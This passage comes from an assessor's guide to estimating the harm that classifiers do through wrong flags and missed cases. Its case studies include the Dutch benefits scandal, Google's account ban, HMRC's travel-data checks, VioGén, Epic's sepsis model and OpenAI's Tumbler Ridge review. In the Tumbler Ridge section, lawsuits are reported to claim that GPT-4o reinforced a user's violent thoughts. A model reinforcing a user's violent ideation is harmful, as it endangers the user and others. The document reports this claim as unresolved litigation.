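The 2024 Tweede Kamer inquiry concluded that all three branches of government had failed. Parliament had passed badly designed laws and not fixed them. The benefits department had acted unlawfully. The highest court had upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, when it reached the opposite result under the same law. The committee concluded from this that the law had always allowed a milder reading. It also found that officials had made the harm worse by sharing unverified fraud signals and risk scores that had no statistical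 basis.

The government at first expected several thousand victims but has now compensated 44,000 people. It counted parents as victims if the tax administration stopped their allowance without first sending a letter that gave them a chance to respond. Sources told the newspaper NRC that such letters did exist in many cases and that at least 20,000 of the people compensated weren't victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Government auditors had confirmed earlier in 2026 that the records of these letters were accurate. The ministry replied that it couldn't tell how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file.

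Officials have finished nearly all the individual assessments, according to a government progress report, 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). Claims for additional damage, such as health problems, are taking longer. A foundation handles one of the two routes for these claims. It settles about 300 a month and would need to settle at least 675 a month to meet the government's target of the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). By October the government was expected to miss this target, and Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) puts the cost of a year's delay at about €200 million.

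The number of people with a claim may also grow. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague published a ruling that holds the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. Three members of parliament, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, have asked the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

### How much did the risk model cause?

The department made its first large demands for repayment between 2008 and 2010, with serious consequences for families, several years before its risk-detection algorithm existed. This complicates Bouwmeester's description of the anti-fraud policy as based on that algorithm, which is how many people remember the scandal.

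The department also chose whom to check in other ways. Under a rule called "high allowance, high risk", it selected anyone who received more than €20,000 a year, which in practice meant the parents with the lowest incomes. In 2014 it acted against 232 parents because they all used the same childminding agency, and it stopped almost all of their allowances. When it was about to fall short of the €25 million a year that it had promised to recover, it put 2,000 more people under intensive scrutiny, taking staff from the team that handled objections.

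| Harm | Would it have happened without the model? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Repaying the whole allowance over a small error | Yes, for parents selected in other ways | The approach came from the department's and the courts' reading of the law |
| Refusal of a personal payment plan | Yes | Officials used the size of the debt, and the model played no known part |
| Group action against an agency's clients | Probably | Tips started these cases, though investigators added risk scores to some tips |
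| Repeated checks on poor and single parents | Partly | The €20,000 rule selected many of the same people, and the model reinforced this |
| Unequal treatment by nationality inside the model | No | The model used nationality directly, though some investigators also searched by it |
| The selection of a particular family | Usually impossible to tell | The results of the model's runs are missing |

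The main gap is in the last row. The finance ministry gave the Tweede Kamer committee's inquiry training data for only two years, 2014 and 2019, and no results from the model's runs, so the committee couldn't reconstruct how the model had worked. Without those results, nobody can count the harmed parents who first came under suspicion because of their score.

Removing the model wouldn't have ended the checks either, because the department would presumably have given its limited staff for manual checks other applications. But a random selection would have spread the harm differently. A parent who has to repay an allowance of €3,000 has a serious problem but may be able to solve it, while a single parent with a low income who has to repay €25,000 probably can't. By directing checks towards people with large allowances and little money, the model and the €20,000 rule probably increased the damage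 each check did.

Better accuracy would have helped less than one might expect, because the model was supposed to find applications with mistakes, and many of the parents whose lives were ruined had made one. They were true positives. A more accurate model would have found more mistakes, such as missing postcodes, and might have ruined more families as long as the all-or-nothing approach applied. Estimating the rate of wrong flags is still necessary, but here it would have left out much of the harm.

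### Photographs for a doctor

In August 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* on a father in San Francisco, identified only as Mark. In February 2021 his young son had painful swelling of the genitals. A nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics, which cured the problem. Mark had taken the pictures on an Android phone that backed them up to Google's servers.

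Google looks for child abuse images with a program that recognises copies of images known to investigators and a classifier that searches for new ones. Mark's photographs were new, so only the classifier could have found them. Google says that an employee reviews such images before the company reports them. But the photographs didn't show why they had been taken, and nobody at Google asked Mark before acting.

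Two days after Mark took the photographs, Google disabled his account because of "harmful content". He lost his email, his contacts and the photographs of his son's first years. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his mobile provider. Without the number he couldn't receive the security codes he needed to sign in to accounts with other companies.

Google also reported him to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, which forwards them to the police. The San Francisco police obtained warrants for his searches, location history, messages and photographs. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred and tried to tell him, but Mark's phone number and email address no longer worked. He learned of the investigation only from a letter that arrived in December 2021.

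Mark had already appealed through Google's online form, and the company had refused without giving a reason. After the police cleared him, he asked the investigator to tell Google, but the investigator said he could do nothing. Mark appealed again with the police report, and Google refused again. The company told Hill that it stood by its decision and mentioned a video in his account that showed a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark thought it must have been an innocent family moment. The medical photographs may not have been the only reason for the refusal, then.

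Acting on the same suspicion, the police gathered evidence before deciding, while Google imposed the penalty first. The police were better placed than Mark to examine the evidence, since they had a copy of his account and he couldn't open it. Their conclusion had no effect on Google, which had no duty to adopt it. An assessor who traced only the route from Google to the police would have listed the recipients correctly but missed that no correction came back to Google.

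The wrongful bans of Meta accounts, covered in a later step, raise the same problem of how people can appeal when their account is gone. For each action on the list, the assessor should therefore check whether the operator can still reach the person after it takes effect, and whether the person can still prove who they are, get at their own evidence and contact someone who can reverse the decision. The simplest way to check is to disable a test account completely and have a colleague try to recover it using only what a locked-out customer would have.

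## Estimating how many people will be wrongly flagged

The assessor next has to estimate how many people will be given a wrong label. An operator's accuracy figures can make that number look much smaller than it is.

### From error rates to people

The estimate starts from the number of cases, *N*, and three rates. The base rate, *b*, is the share of all cases that really have the property sought. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of those cases that the classifier flags. The false positive rate, *f*, is the share of the remaining cases that it flags wrongly. The classifier then produces *Nbs* right flags and *N*(1 − *b*)*f* wrong ones. Precision, the share of flagged cases that really have the property, is the number of right flags divided by the number of all flags:

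precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

*N* cancels out, so precision is the same for a thousand cases as for a million, but the number of wrong flags grows in proportion to *N*.

Suppose a benefits office screens 1,000,000 claims, of which 1% are ineligible. Its classifier flags 80% of ineligible claims (its sensitivity) and 2% of eligible ones (its false positive rate). It therefore flags 8,000 of the 10,000 ineligible claims and 19,800 of the 990,000 eligible ones, so its precision is 8,000 / 27,800, or about 29%. The office could truthfully say that the classifier flags only 2% of eligible claimants, but about seven in ten of the people it flags would be eligible.

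The classifier in the earlier example of 1,000 claims wrongly flagged 10% of honest claimants, five times the rate here, but had a precision of 47%. The difference is that one claim in ten was fraudulent there, and only one in a hundred is ineligible here. With the same classifier and other base rates, the office would get these results:

| Base rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | All flags | Precision |
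|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16,000 | 19,600 | 35,600 | 45% |
| 1% | 8,000 | 19,800 | 27,800 | 29% |
| 0.5% | 4,000 | 19,900 | 23,900 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 19,980 | 20,780 | 4% |

When the base rate halves from 1% to 0.5%, precision falls from 29% to 17%, even though the classifier hasn't changed. The total number of flags falls by only 14%, so a manager who watches the weekly count could easily miss the drop in precision. A successful campaign can lower the base rate this much by itself, because it removes ineligible claimants.

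Reducing wrong flags usually raises precision more than catching more guilty people does. With a base rate of 1%, perfect sensitivity would raise precision only to 34%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 45%.

The rates are uncertain. To estimate the base rate, somebody has to check a random sample of all cases, including unflagged ones. Checking only the flagged cases gives precision but not sensitivity, because it doesn't find the cases the classifier missed. An audit of 1,000 random claims would find about 10 ineligible ones on average, but could easily find 5 or 16 by chance, which would put the precision estimate at 17% or 39%. The assessor should therefore use a range of rates in the calculation and report the resulting range.

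### Travel records and child benefit

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but HMRC may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. Some families move abroad and keep receiving the money. To find them, HMRC used passenger details that the Home Office, the interior ministry, collects from airlines. The fullest account of what followed is *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error*, published in June 2026 by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

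HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, which compared them with its travel records and told HMRC which claimants seemed to have been outside the UK for 12 weeks or more. This data matching may not have involved machine learning, but it is still a classifier because it sorts every claimant into one of two categories. The arithmetic above needs only the counts of right and wrong flags, and a flag affects a claimant in the same way whether a written rule or a neural network produced it.

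The travel records had known gaps. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so a family that cancelled a holiday at the last minute could appear to have left. HMRC used only flight data, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry could appear never to have returned. The Home Office told HMRC not to determine residency from the data alone.

### The 2024 pilot

HMRC tested the idea between March and December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches. HMRC removed 79 for reasons such as the claimant's death or an existing enquiry. Experienced compliance staff then searched the payroll tax system, Pay As You Earn (PAYE), for signs that claimants were still working in the UK, and removed another 527. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 people, suspended their payments immediately and asked for proof of residence. It found 2,245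 of them (61%) ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries.

HMRC thought this percentage supported suspending payments immediately. It also forecast savings of about £14 for every £1 spent, while the government usually expects at least £3 from this kind of work.

If the 527 people with UK jobs are included, the match wrongly flagged 1,938 of the nearly 200,000 eligible claimants in the sample, a false positive rate of just under 1%. Yet 46% of the matches HMRC investigated were wrong. Before expanding the scheme, HMRC estimated that the eligible claimants it would draw in would make up less than 1% of all recipients, or fewer than 69,000 of 6.9 million families.

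The pilot's results also changed after HMRC first reported them. An earlier ministerial answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*, gave 933 as the number of eligible people among the 3,656. The National Audit Office later reported 1,411, so 478 more people were counted as eligible, presumably because some of them appealed or sent more evidence.

### What HMRC changed before the rollout

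HMRC had planned to staff the national rollout with experienced people from its tax credits work, but they weren't available in time, so it used temporary staff. Checking payroll records takes judgement, since an occupational pension or a foreign employer can look like a UK job, and HMRC thought the check was too complicated for newcomers. At a workshop in May 2025, working-level staff moved the payroll check to the end of the process, after the suspension. In *Child Benefit*, Treasury minister Tomlinson (2026) later told Parliament that the aim had been to streamline the process.

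The same workshop approved a longer form for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area. The pilot had suggested that HMRC needed more information about rights under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, so the form grew from 14 questions to 73. HMRC sent it to everyone with a European destination, whatever their nationality, and never tested it.

The rollout also accidentally covered absences over the previous five years, while the pilot had covered only the previous 12 months. The Home Office was matching about the same proportion of claimants as before, so HMRC didn't notice the change until after the rollout had begun. The longer period made the match more likely to flag a parent for an absence that ended before the child was born.

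No senior official was responsible for the whole scheme, and nobody formally assessed the risk of these changes. HMRC considered the changes internal matters, so it didn't tell the board that had approved the data sharing. An internal assessment had called the risk of wrongly stopping payments "remote" and "tolerable", according to The Detail's *Around 90% of NI parents were wrongly targeted*.

### The 2025 rollout

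HMRC started in August 2025 with a few hundred enquiries a week. In mid-September, the number of new enquiries rose from 268 one week to 1,438 the next. Claimants had a month to reply to the first letter, and HMRC didn't begin deciding cases until October, so it expanded the scheme before it had any results from the new process.

By mid-October, calls from claimants and letters from members of parliament had made the problem obvious. HMRC still opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week. It stopped at the end of the month, after suspending payments to 23,794 claimants. It then trained the temporary staff to do a simplified payroll check, which restored 5,327 payments by the middle of November.

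The National Audit Office compared the outcomes as of April 2026. To make the comparison fair, it counted everyone removed by the payroll check, whether before or after a suspension.

| | 2024 pilot | 2025 rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed by the payroll check | 527 (13%), before suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
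| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

Because the check was moved, thousands of people with UK jobs lost payments they would have kept under the pilot's rules. The move can't by itself explain the fall from 54% to 38%, though, because both columns include the payroll cases.

HMRC attributes the fall to its decision, once the problems emerged, to relax the rules and let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents. It adds that the simplified payroll check was less thorough than the original and favoured the claimant. The National Audit Office agrees that the telephone option probably lowered the standard of evidence.

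This is plausible, but it also makes the pilot's figure less reliable. If the result depends so heavily on how much paperwork HMRC demands, either the rollout cleared some people who had emigrated, or the pilot cut off some eligible people who couldn't produce the documents. HMRC also ended payments to people who never replied and counted them as ineligible, although some may have been ill or given up. The five-year search period could also have contributed to the fall, and the published figures don't separate its effect from that of the telephone calls.

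### Early results and local results

HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), gave parliament's Treasury Committee newer figures in September. By 27 July, HMRC had found about 14,400 of the claimants eligible and 9,300 ineligible. The ineligible claimants made up 39% of closed cases, and about 100 cases were still open.

Calculating precision earlier would have given a very different answer. Only 8% of the cases closed by the end of November were ineligible, but by February the share was 41%. Eligible claimants wanted their money back and replied quickly, while the last cases HMRC decided were those of people who hadn't replied. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports that in January HMRC told parliament that just under 5% of the people whose payments it had stopped were non-compliant, with 5,600 cases still open. Beyond the Vote's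 *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) describes recording errors that HMRC also later found in its interim figures. An assessor should wait until nearly every case in a batch has closed before calculating its precision.

Wrong flags were much more common in Northern Ireland than in the country as a whole. HMRC opened 826 enquiries there, and 744 of the claimants, or 90%, were eligible. Many families fly from Belfast and return through Dublin, and because nobody checks UK passports at the land border, the Home Office had no record of their return. Almost 80% of the flags in Northern Ireland had already been wrong in the pilot, according to figures obtained by The Detail. The national average barely reflected this problem, because the region supplied so few cases that leaving it out would raise the rollout's overall precision only from 39% to 40%.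 The assessor therefore needs a separate estimate for any group whose records or habits differ from the average, such as people who live near a border.

### The "small" burden

HMRC had predicted that eligible claimants would face a "small additional administrational burden" in confirming their entitlement. It thought this better than asking every family to reconfirm periodically.

One mother in Northern Ireland, whom The Detail calls Maria, took a short family holiday in early 2025 and returned via Dublin. HMRC later suspended her payments, sent her a 12-page form and asked for three months of bank statements, letters from her child's school and hospital records. Other claimants told reporters about demands for repayment and the stress of suddenly losing income. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about the rollout between August and February.

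The forecast described the paperwork but not the missed payments. At 2026–27 rates a family with two children receives about £45 a week, so a ten-week suspension would leave it £450 short. HMRC backdated the payments of people it found eligible, but that doesn't help with a bill due during the suspension. HMRC had completed 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. It couldn't calculate families' average wait.

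By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of about £63. Neither this low total nor the low number of complaints is good evidence of how claimants fared, though HMRC cites both. Claimants had to show financial loss or distress to get compensation, and complaints about Child Benefit didn't rise in October even though the calls did.

### Savings and the 2026 rollout

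The 2025 rollout saved an estimated £60 million, whereas HMRC had expected to save £128 million in the first year by finding 20,475 ineligible claims. The actual savings are still large, at roughly £6,500 for each ineligible claimant, and are the best argument for the scheme. The National Audit Office urged HMRC not to be deterred from trying new methods.

HMRC could still have saved most of that money without suspending payments immediately. The average family on Child Benefit has 1.7 children and receives about £40 a week. Paying 9,300 ineligible claimants for an extra month would have cost about £1.6 million, or less than 3% of the savings, and HMRC could have tried to recover it. The extra month would have given about 14,400 eligible claimants a chance to respond before losing any money.

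HMRC adopted that order when it restarted in March 2026. It begins with the payroll check again. Claimants now have a month to respond before HMRC suspends the payment, and those who don't respond have another month before it makes a final decision. The Home Office data now include journeys by ferry and through the Channel Tunnel, and HMRC excludes people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland. It also asks for two types of evidence instead of four. At first it opened only 50 enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how staff handled every case. From late April it opened 100 a week. The cap limited how many people a new mistake could affect while HMRC waited for results.

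HMRC now runs the scheme as routine business. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries, so the weekly number must have risen well above 100. It had closed about 650 of the new cases, and Marks reports that almost half of these claimants were ineligible, compared with 39% in 2025.

That comparison is too favourable to the new process, because the payroll check now removes people before HMRC opens an enquiry, while the 39% includes the 5,327 people it removed after their enquiries had opened. Without them, about 51% of the closed cases from 2025 were ineligible, so the new figure shows no improvement beyond the return of the check. The new figure may still rise, since the cases that closed last in 2025 were mostly ineligible.

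### What a pilot's error rate covers

An error rate measured in a pilot applies only to the process, data and population used in that pilot. HMRC changed the process when it moved the payroll check, and it changed the data when it extended the search period to five years. The Northern Irish results show that the error rate for a whole population may not apply to a part of it.

HMRC could have used the pilot's records to anticipate the effect of at least one of these changes, the removal of the payroll check. HMRC's own evaluation counted 933 eligible people among the 3,656 who lost payments in the pilot, or 26%. At that rate, about 6,100 of the rollout's 23,794 suspensions would have been wrong. Without the payroll check, the pilot would have suspended payments to another 527 people, all of them eligible. That would have raised the wrong share to 35%, or about 8,300 people in the rollout.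 Replacing the 933 with the National Audit Office's later count of 1,411 raises it to 46%, or about 11,000.

The actual number was about 14,400. Even the later count couldn't have predicted the other 3,400 or so, because the pilot contained no five-year absences or telephone confirmations.

An assessor can treat any difference between the pilot and the launch the same way. If the pilot's records contain enough information, the assessor reruns the old cases under the new rules and recounts the wrong flags. If they don't, the operator runs a small batch under the new rules and waits for those cases to close before expanding.

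HMRC may soon need to estimate this again. Marks expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million forecast in 2024. To make up some of the difference, HMRC is considering a longer search period, with safeguards against flagging absences from before the claim began. Neither the pilot nor the 2025 rollout provides an error rate for this plan. The pilot covered only 12 months, and the rollout covered five years but lacked those safeguards and also included several other changes.

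## Judging the harm of a missed case in triage

Triage means sorting cases by urgency or risk to decide who gets attention first, or at all. The most harmful label in triage is often the reassuring one. A patient labelled "low risk" waits longer or sees nobody, but nobody would notice this as a penalty on a list of actions taken.

When a classifier misses somebody, the harm comes from the danger it failed to detect, such as an infection or a violent husband, and the operator can't limit how severe that harm becomes. The operator controls only how many people the classifier misses and how long they wait before someone checks on them again. Operators can limit the harm from a wrong flag because they decide what happens next. For example, they can cap payment suspensions at two weeks.

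A missed case does extra harm only if the label takes away help the person would otherwise have had. A missing alert may change little if doctors examine every patient anyway, but if the label replaces the examination, the patient may lose their only chance of having the problem found. For each reassuring label, the assessor should therefore ask who else would notice the danger, and how soon.

### The threshold that minimises expected cost

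If a wrong flag costs C_FP, a missed case costs C_FN and *p* is the probability that a case is dangerous, the threshold rule given earlier becomes:

act when *p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If a missed case costs *k* times as much as a wrong flag, the threshold is 1 / (1 + *k*):

| Cost of a missed case, in wrong flags | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
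| 100 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |

As the harm assigned to a missed case grows relative to that of a false alarm, the probability threshold for flagging a patient approaches zero. In a hospital where even the healthiest patient has a 0.2% chance of a dangerous condition, treating a missed case as 500 times as harmful as a false alarm is enough to flag everybody. The classifier then no longer helps staff choose whom to see, and the hospital still has more patients than they can handle.

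The rule can also be used to work out a ratio from a threshold. An operator who acts only above a threshold *t* is treating a missed case as (1 − *t*) / *t* times as harmful as a wrong flag, so a threshold of 20% implies a ratio of 4. Many operators have never chosen a ratio, so it helps to calculate the one their threshold implies and ask whether they would defend it to the family of someone the system missed.

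The rule depends on three assumptions. The probabilities have to be right, because near a threshold of 1% a small error in the score changes the decision. C_FN should include only the harm that acting would have prevented, so if protection stops half of all attacks, C_FN is half the harm of an attack. The team also needs enough staff to act on every flag. Otherwise, a wrong flag does more harm than it seems to, because staff may act on it instead of helping somebody in danger (a later step covers overload).

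### How VioGén decides who gets protection

Since 2007, Spanish police have used VioGén to assess the risk to women who report violence by a current or former partner. It covers the whole country except Catalonia and the Basque Country. According to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), an officer interviews the woman, checks other sources and answers 35 questions, such as whether the man used a weapon. VioGén weights the answers and assigns a risk level. It doesn't use machine learning, and its cut-offs are fixed, according to the current protocol, the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025).

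Each level requires the police to take certain measures. Women at the lowest level mainly get follow-up calls. At higher levels the police patrol near the woman's home and track the man's movements, and at the top level they guard her around the clock. The level also determines how often officers reassess the case. The case numbers below are sums of the age groups in *Datos estadísticos* (2026), the ministry's statistics for May.

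| Level | Active cases | Share | Time limit for each later reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 87,005 | 84.5% | 90 days, or 60 if a court measure is in force |
| Medium | 14,736 | 14.3% | 30 days |
| High | 1,168 | 1.1% | 7 days |
| Extreme | 28 | 0.03% | 72 hours |

A low rating removes other protections as well. If no court measure is in force and the officer sees no conditions that could lead to another attack, the police can close a low-risk case, which ends direct monitoring. VioGén can warn judges and prosecutors that a case may turn lethal, but only if the case is rated medium risk or above.

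Until 2025 there was a fifth level, "no appreciable risk". The ministry abolished it partly because some women with that rating later suffered serious attacks.

Officers using VioGén may raise a risk level but not lower it, which makes sense when a missed case does far more harm than a wrong flag. They rarely change the level at all. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, traces the usual figure to 2014 research in which the rating stayed the same 95% of the time. Officials gave The New York Times the same figure a decade later. The 2014 research predates the current protocol, and we can't tell from the figure whether officers agreed with the ratings or just accepted them.

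### The women killed after a low rating

Between 2007 and 2024, current or former partners killed 990 women in Spain, and 247 of them had a VioGén assessment. The ministry wouldn't disclose their ratings. The New York Times found the ratings of 98 women in reports by a judicial agency, and 55 of the 98 had been rated at negligible or low risk.

One of the women was Stefany González Escarraman, who went to the police near Seville in 2016 after her husband punched and choked her. VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. He killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess her risk properly and to protect her.

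Lobna Hemid got a restraining order in January 2022, after VioGén rated her risk as low. Her husband largely ignored it, according to her family. Her brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help and was told that the police wouldn't do anything because of the low score. Her husband killed her seven weeks after the assessment. The police hadn't interviewed the neighbours, and according to a police report, Hemid was tired during questioning and wanted to go home. With a more thorough interview, the same algorithm might have rated her risk differently.

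In both cases other people used the rating as a reason to do less, so its effects went beyond fewer police patrols. Judges don't always follow the rating. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that María del Carmen Gutiérrez, who handles such cases in Málaga, said she sometimes grants restraining orders to women with low ratings. Lina was killed within three weeks of her assessment, before the end of the 30 days that a medium rating gave the police to follow up.

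### Why the deaths don't settle whether officers would do better

Of the 98 women killed, 55 had a low VioGén rating, which is fewer than we would expect if the ratings were completely uninformative. In 2024, 83% of women in the system had a low rating, so uninformative ratings would have given one to about 81 of the 98. On these figures, a woman rated medium or above was nearly four times as likely to be killed as a woman rated lower. The comparison is rough, because the deaths and the 83% come from different years. It probably also understates how well the ratings work, since police protection presumably saved some of the women with higher ratings.

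In March 2026 Madrid's regional government asked for a review of the questionnaires because three of the last four women killed there had been rated low risk (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026). About 88% of Madrid's active cases are rated low, so four deaths are far too few to show whether the ratings help.

The ministry adds that some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or involved a different partner. Killings are also rare, at about one in 3,300 women assessed, so no questionnaire could identify most of the women who are killed without also selecting thousands of others.

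None of this shows that VioGén is better than officers. It may beat chance and still miss women whom an experienced officer would have recognised were in danger. Testing this would require a record of what officers thought before they saw the rating. Ujué Agudo, who studies how AI influences human decisions, suggested to The New York Times that people should state their own decision first. This would be easy to introduce, and within a year the ministry could compare officers' decisions with VioGén's ratings.

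The closest evidence comes from Britain, where most police forces use a standard form called DASH to guide officers' judgement. *Predicting Domestic Abuse (Fairly) and Police Risk Assessment* (Turner, Brown and Medina-Ariza, 2022) found that statistical models predicted further abuse more accurately than officers' gradings for every ethnic and socioeconomic group examined. However, the answers on the DASH form added almost nothing to the models' accuracy, which is less encouraging for a system that relies on a questionnaire. Medina has also said that VioGén's effectiveness remains unclear.

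The ministry points out that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. VioGén may well have contributed to the fall, but policing, the courts and women's willingness to report have presumably changed too. According to Eticas, researchers who helped develop the system have done most of the studies of it. Eticas offered to do a free and confidential internal audit, but the audit never took place. Juan José López-Ossorio, who helped create VioGén and works for the ministry, dismissed Eticas's external audit because it didn't use VioGén's data. That criticism is fair, but the ministry controls the data.

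An assessor can learn more from repeat attacks than from killings because repeat attacks are common enough to count. About 14% of the women rated low have reported further harm. Under the threshold rule, the average woman in this group should get more protection if an attack does more than about six times as much harm as unnecessary protection, assuming that protection always works. If protection prevented only one attack in four, an attack would have to do about 25 times as much harm. Many people would consider an attack harmful enough to meet either threshold.

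Staffing limits how many low-risk cases can be moved up to medium. Moving a tenth of them would add 8,700 women to the 15,932 now at medium or above, an increase of 55%. A police union says that in some places one officer is already responsible for more than 100 victims. The cut-off between "low" and "medium" therefore partly reflects how many officers Spain employs, but a woman told her risk is low has no way of knowing this.

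### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection that needs quick treatment. Epic, whose software manages patient records in many American hospitals, supplied a model that repeatedly scored each patient's risk of developing sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model's first version on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019.

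Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, a base rate of 7%. At the researchers' threshold, the model flagged 843 of them and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18%, so its precision was 12%. A randomly chosen patient with sepsis scored higher than a randomly chosen patient without it 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported.

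The 1,709 missed cases were patients in hospital beds, and doctors often recognised sepsis without the model. Only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 alerts, so the model added little to what doctors were already doing. For the same reason, its misses probably did less harm than its sensitivity suggests, unless staff had started to take the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient was fine, which the study didn't measure.

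Later research on the first version was mixed. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) looked only at scores from before doctors suspected sepsis, and found that the model ranked patients no better than chance. Apparently it had been relying on signs that doctors were already worried. But in a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) found that patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours when staff could see the model's alerts, compared with 3.0 hours when they couldn't. Patients whose staff could see the alerts also spent more days alive and out of hospital over the following four weeks. Even a weak classifier can help if a missed case still gets ordinary care and somebody acts on the alerts.

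Epic revised the model in 2022, changing the data it uses and the definition of when sepsis begins. It also advised hospitals to adjust the model to their own patients. An assessor therefore shouldn't use the 2021 figures to judge a current version.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

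OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. According to a letter from its vice-president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026), an automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers banned it for breaking the company's rules. They found no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, which was the threshold for telling the police. After the police named the killer, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which it had failed to detect. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police.

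The classifier correctly flagged an account that turned out to belong to a killer. The miss came at the next step, when reviewers banned the account instead of referring it to police. An assessor who measured only the automated system would have counted this case as a success. The ban also meant OpenAI could no longer see what she was writing in that account, and it didn't stop her from opening another.

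Much of the rest is in dispute. Families of the victims filed seven lawsuits in San Francisco in April 2026. NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) summarises their claims:

- The automated system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning".
- A safety team urged managers to notify the authorities, and the company's leaders chose to deactivate the account instead.
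- The ChatGPT model she used, GPT-4o, was a defective product that reinforced violent thoughts.

No court has ruled on these claims. *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* (Giansante, 2026) also describes a debate among employees, some of whom wanted to alert the police, but O'Leary's letter doesn't mention one. Thirty more plaintiffs have since joined (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). In September the province sued as well, and its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to hand over the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Unless the conversations become public, outsiders can't judge whether the reviewers' decision was reasonable at the time. Nobody knows what the police would have done with a report.

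OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for referrals. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company considers one. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and regular reviews of its automated thresholds. According to O'Leary, OpenAI would refer the same account today.

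According to the letter, OpenAI worked with experts on these criteria "several months ago", so the work probably began before the shooting. If so, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned, but the letter doesn't say whether it did. An operator who lowers a threshold should always recheck old cases against the new one, since people the old threshold missed may still be in danger or dangerous.

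The main objection to the new policy concerns privacy. People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell anyone else, and with a lower threshold OpenAI will report more people to the police for fantasies, fiction or despair. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 500 million users are planning an attack, and the company refers 80 of them along with one in every 100,000 other users. It would report about 5,000 harmless people, and fewer than 2% of its referrals would be correct.

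Under the threshold rule, this could still be justified if a missed attack did more than about 62 times as much harm as a wrong referral and the police could prevent the attack. If they could prevent only one in ten attacks, the ratio would have to be more than about 620, which is a harder condition to meet. A wrong referral can be very harmful, as it was for the father whom Google reported over medical photographs of his son.

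The calculation also leaves out people who are never flagged. If users learn that the company may pass their conversations to the police, some who are thinking about violence or suicide will stop talking about it and may lose a chance to be directed to help. The law professor Eric Goldman made a related point to NPR, warning that overly strict regulation could make chatbots less useful to the people who need them. The harm from users staying silent depends on the policy as a whole, so it has to be weighed separately from any threshold for individual cases. Nobody seems to have measured it.

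### A trial that counted the missed cancers

In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, AI software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them read it. This reduced their reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

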